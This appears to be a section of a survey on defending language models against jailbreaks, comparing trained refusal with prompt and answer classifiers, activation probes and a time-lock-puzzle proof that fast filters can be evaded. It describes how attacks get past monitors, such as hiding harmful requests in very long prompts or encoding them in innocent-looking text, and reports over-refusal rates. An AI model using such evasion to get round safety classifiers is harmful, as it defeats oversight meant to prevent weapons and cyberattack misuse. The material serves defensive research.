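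The defender in these tests received thousands of labelled triggers, which someone who has never seen an attack doesn't have. In another test, Kaneko used an existing method to work out likely triggers from the poisoned model. These were good enough when the trigger combined up to eight pieces of text, but the method sometimes failed with nine pieces and usually failed with ten. The proof also doesn't cover attacks on training data in which the attacker designs the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key.

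## Language models: separate classifiers or trained refusal

The classifiers in the earlier sections pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model such as Claude or Gemini writes text in reply to a prompt. Some people try to make these models write things like instructions for chemical weapons, so developers train them to refuse. An attacker can reword or disguise the request until the model complies. A prompt that gets past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

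Developers can train a language model to refuse a harmful request however the attacker words it, which is roughly like building a robust classifier. They can also add a separate classifier that reads the prompt, the answer or both, and blocks anything that looks harmful. This is roughly like adding a detector.

### Differences from attacks on images

Jailbreaks have no perturbation radius. An attacker can translate a request, rewrite every word of it or hide it in a long document, and there is no standard way to measure how much these changes alter the request. Robust accuracy therefore has no clear meaning here, and Tramèr's half-radius theorem doesn't apply. Researchers instead report what share of a given set of attacks succeeds.

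For language models, blocking an attack is often the correct response. A person asking for weapon instructions should get a refusal, whereas a car that rejects a defaced stop sign still needs to know what the sign says. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) calls an attack direct when the user is the attacker. An attack can also come through outside content, such as hidden instructions in a web page that the model reads for an honest user. Blocking does more harm in that case because the user still needs an answer.

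Most of these classifiers learn from examples of harmful text, so they aren't anomaly detectors. Looking for unusual text would probably work badly, since a harmful request can be written in ordinary English. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies a case in between, with one to ten harmful examples and many normal ones. Training on the extra normal examples generally worked better than using equal numbers of each.

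### The first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the classifiers that Anthropic trained to guard its Claude models. The constitution in the title is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, written in plain language. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

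1. Use a language model without refusal training to write prompts and answers for each category in the constitution.
2. Translate and paraphrase these examples, and disguise some of them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Have a language model invent further attacks.
4. Add a large pool of harmless text, then train one classifier on prompts and another on answers.

The second classifier checks an answer while the model is writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it predicts whether the full answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score passes a threshold. One high score is enough, so the training gradually shifts from the current score to the highest score so far:

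$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,s_t + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} s_\tau$$

Here $s_t$ is the score at token *t*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. At the end of training, the prediction at the third token is 0.7, so training still penalises the classifier for the earlier spike.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a subject. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though it could have been as few as 3,200. Nobody submitted an attack that got the model to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the version of the classifiers they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist jailbreaks.

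Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version to block content about chemical weapons and ran automated tests on it. The tests included kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The guarded model blocked 95% of the attacks, compared with 14% for the same model relying on trained refusal alone. The classifiers increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The increase in refusals was larger for questions about chemistry.

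### Classifiers and trained refusal on the same attacks

Sharma and colleagues also took a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme and ran them against four versions of the system.

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without refusal training | 16% |
| Model with refusal training | 14% |
| Refusal training and a prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

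Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because many attackers had toned down their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that could work. The two classifiers stopped nearly all the rest.

The classifiers in the table refused 44% of traffic. An improved pair with the same constitution did even better on these prompts and refused about 1.74% of traffic, but the attackers had no chance to adapt to that pair. Trained refusal was also at a disadvantage, because the model had ordinary safety training rather than training aimed at these attacks.

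Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, tested a defence closer to adversarial training, aimed only at stopping a model from helping someone make a bomb. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on 3,725 attacks and compared it with ordinary safety-trained models and several classifiers. The fine-tuned models resisted all 321 known jailbreaks in the test, but each failed against at least one new kind of attack.

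Each classifier also failed at least once. To compare them with trained refusal, Wang and colleagues lowered each classifier's threshold until it caught every successful jailbreak, and counted it as a failure if it then refused more than 5% of harmless requests. This is a strict test, since one missed jailbreak can force the threshold very low. Wang and colleagues' own classifier, which had no adjustable threshold, failed because it missed one of the 321 known jailbreaks.

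The models in that study are now old, but Luo and Han found similar weaknesses in somewhat newer ones. They tested trained refusal alone, giving attackers up to 36 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. Plain requests succeeded for 8 goals on GPT-4o and 6 on Claude Sonnet 4, while the most effective disguise succeeded for 98 and 60 respectively. The models' developers may not have prepared for these attacks.

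Luo and Han then tested 15 added defences, including classifiers and methods that rewrite the prompt. None was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of normal answers. Luo and Han didn't vary the refusal training itself, so their results can't show how much of it a developer could safely remove.

### A cheaper version in 2026

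Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that some attacks got past the first system because neither classifier processed the prompt and the answer together. They replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the prompt. It was more robust but used 50% more compute.

They reduced the compute needed by checking exchanges in two stages. The first stage uses little compute, checks every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. It can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block exchanges itself. In the final system, the first stage passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system refused 0.05%.

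| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with about 23.7% for the system in the first row, if that system's added cost matched the 2025 version's. The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, while their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Its 0.05% comes from a month in which the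 classifiers ran on real traffic without blocking anything.

The evidence that the final system is more secure than the old one is weak because it rests on so few serious weaknesses. Attackers found one in the final system after about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the old system's rate, they would have found between three and four. A system no better than the old one would still do this well about 12% of the time.

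None of these attackers found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss what a more determined attacker would find.

Hiding from the classifiers also has a drawback for the attacker, as it did in Frederickson and colleagues' poisoning tests. Two methods of disguise cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two methods suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

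### Monitors that read the model's activations

The first stage of the final system is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and sums the results to score each token. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a medium-sized open model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

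Like ADA, a probe detects signs of trouble inside the network, but it learns them from examples of harm. In a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the separate classifier. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes. All of these systems had a false alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary conversations. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifiers did. The attackers also hadn't written the recorded prompts to fool the probe.

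*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests to help with cyberattacks. Harmless cybersecurity requests are hard to separate from harmful ones because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that Kramár and colleagues prompted to act as a classifier, with the probe they selected.

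| Test prompts | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Miss | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 6.1% |
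| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | Miss | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful requests disguised by another model | Miss | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe performs about as well as the language model overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Both do much worse on the prompts that matter most, which are well-disguised attacks and harmless questions about security. At a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts, so it would need a second check before the system refused anyone. Sending the 8% of prompts the probe was least certain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

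Simple probes also failed on long prompts. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a harmful request of 100 tokens barely changes the average of a 900,000-token prompt. The selected probe averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the length of the rest of the prompt matters much less.

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds by weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a miss rate. Under the earlier cost formula, this weighting would suit a service where one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and a miss costs about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

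A good average score doesn't guarantee useful alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be recognising malicious content. It also cites a monitor with an AUC of 0.94 whose warnings could make a system less successful at its tasks when they triggered an intervention.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A separate classifier is usually made smaller than the model it guards to save money. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model will miss harmful prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

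The puzzle's solution is

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square it *t* times, one step after another. Someone who knows them can take a shortcut. Suppose *n* is 77, *r* is 2 and *t* is 10. Squaring ten times and keeping only the remainder after division by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ with its remainder after division by 6 × 10, which is 4. They then get 2⁴ = 16 straight away. Real puzzles use far larger numbers.

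The attack in the proof works as follows.

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker uses the digits to make these choices, so the result looks like any other innocent prompt.
3. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't tell the prompt from a real innocent one.
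4. The model recovers the digits from the text, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

The proof assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts vary enough to carry the hidden digits. It also assumes that the filter's designer can query the model but can't read its weights. The model has to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds in them, which Ball and colleagues accept is contrived. They show that such models exist, but they don't show that Claude or Gemini is one. The result is most relevant to someone who buys a model from a developer they don't trust, as in the example of Eve and the tax authority.

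A filter that reads the answer could still catch the attack if the model replies in plain language. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about answer filters, which covers even filters with more computing power than the model, but only where harm is hard to recognise, such as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They accept that a filter is easy to build if anyone can tell whether an answer is harmful. Detailed weapon instructions are probably closer to this easy case, at least when the model hasn't disguised them.

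Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. One of their assumptions doesn't apply to an activation probe, because the probe reads the model's internal state after the model has done the heavy computation. So their theorem doesn't rule out a probe that uses little compute, but it isn't evidence that such a probe would find the hidden request.

### How developers use the two layers in late 2026

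OpenAI's recent documents describe both layers. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, an October 2026 update from OpenAI, includes jailbreak tests among its evaluations of the models' own safety. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the system card for two later models, in which OpenAI reports adjusting their refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes "defense in depth", which combines training the model to behave well with blocking safeguards and monitoring.

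Anthropic appears to rely heavily on classifiers to prevent misuse of its models for cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. In tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious requests least often. The classifiers therefore have to catch more malicious requests, and the model's trained refusals provide less protection when it runs without them.
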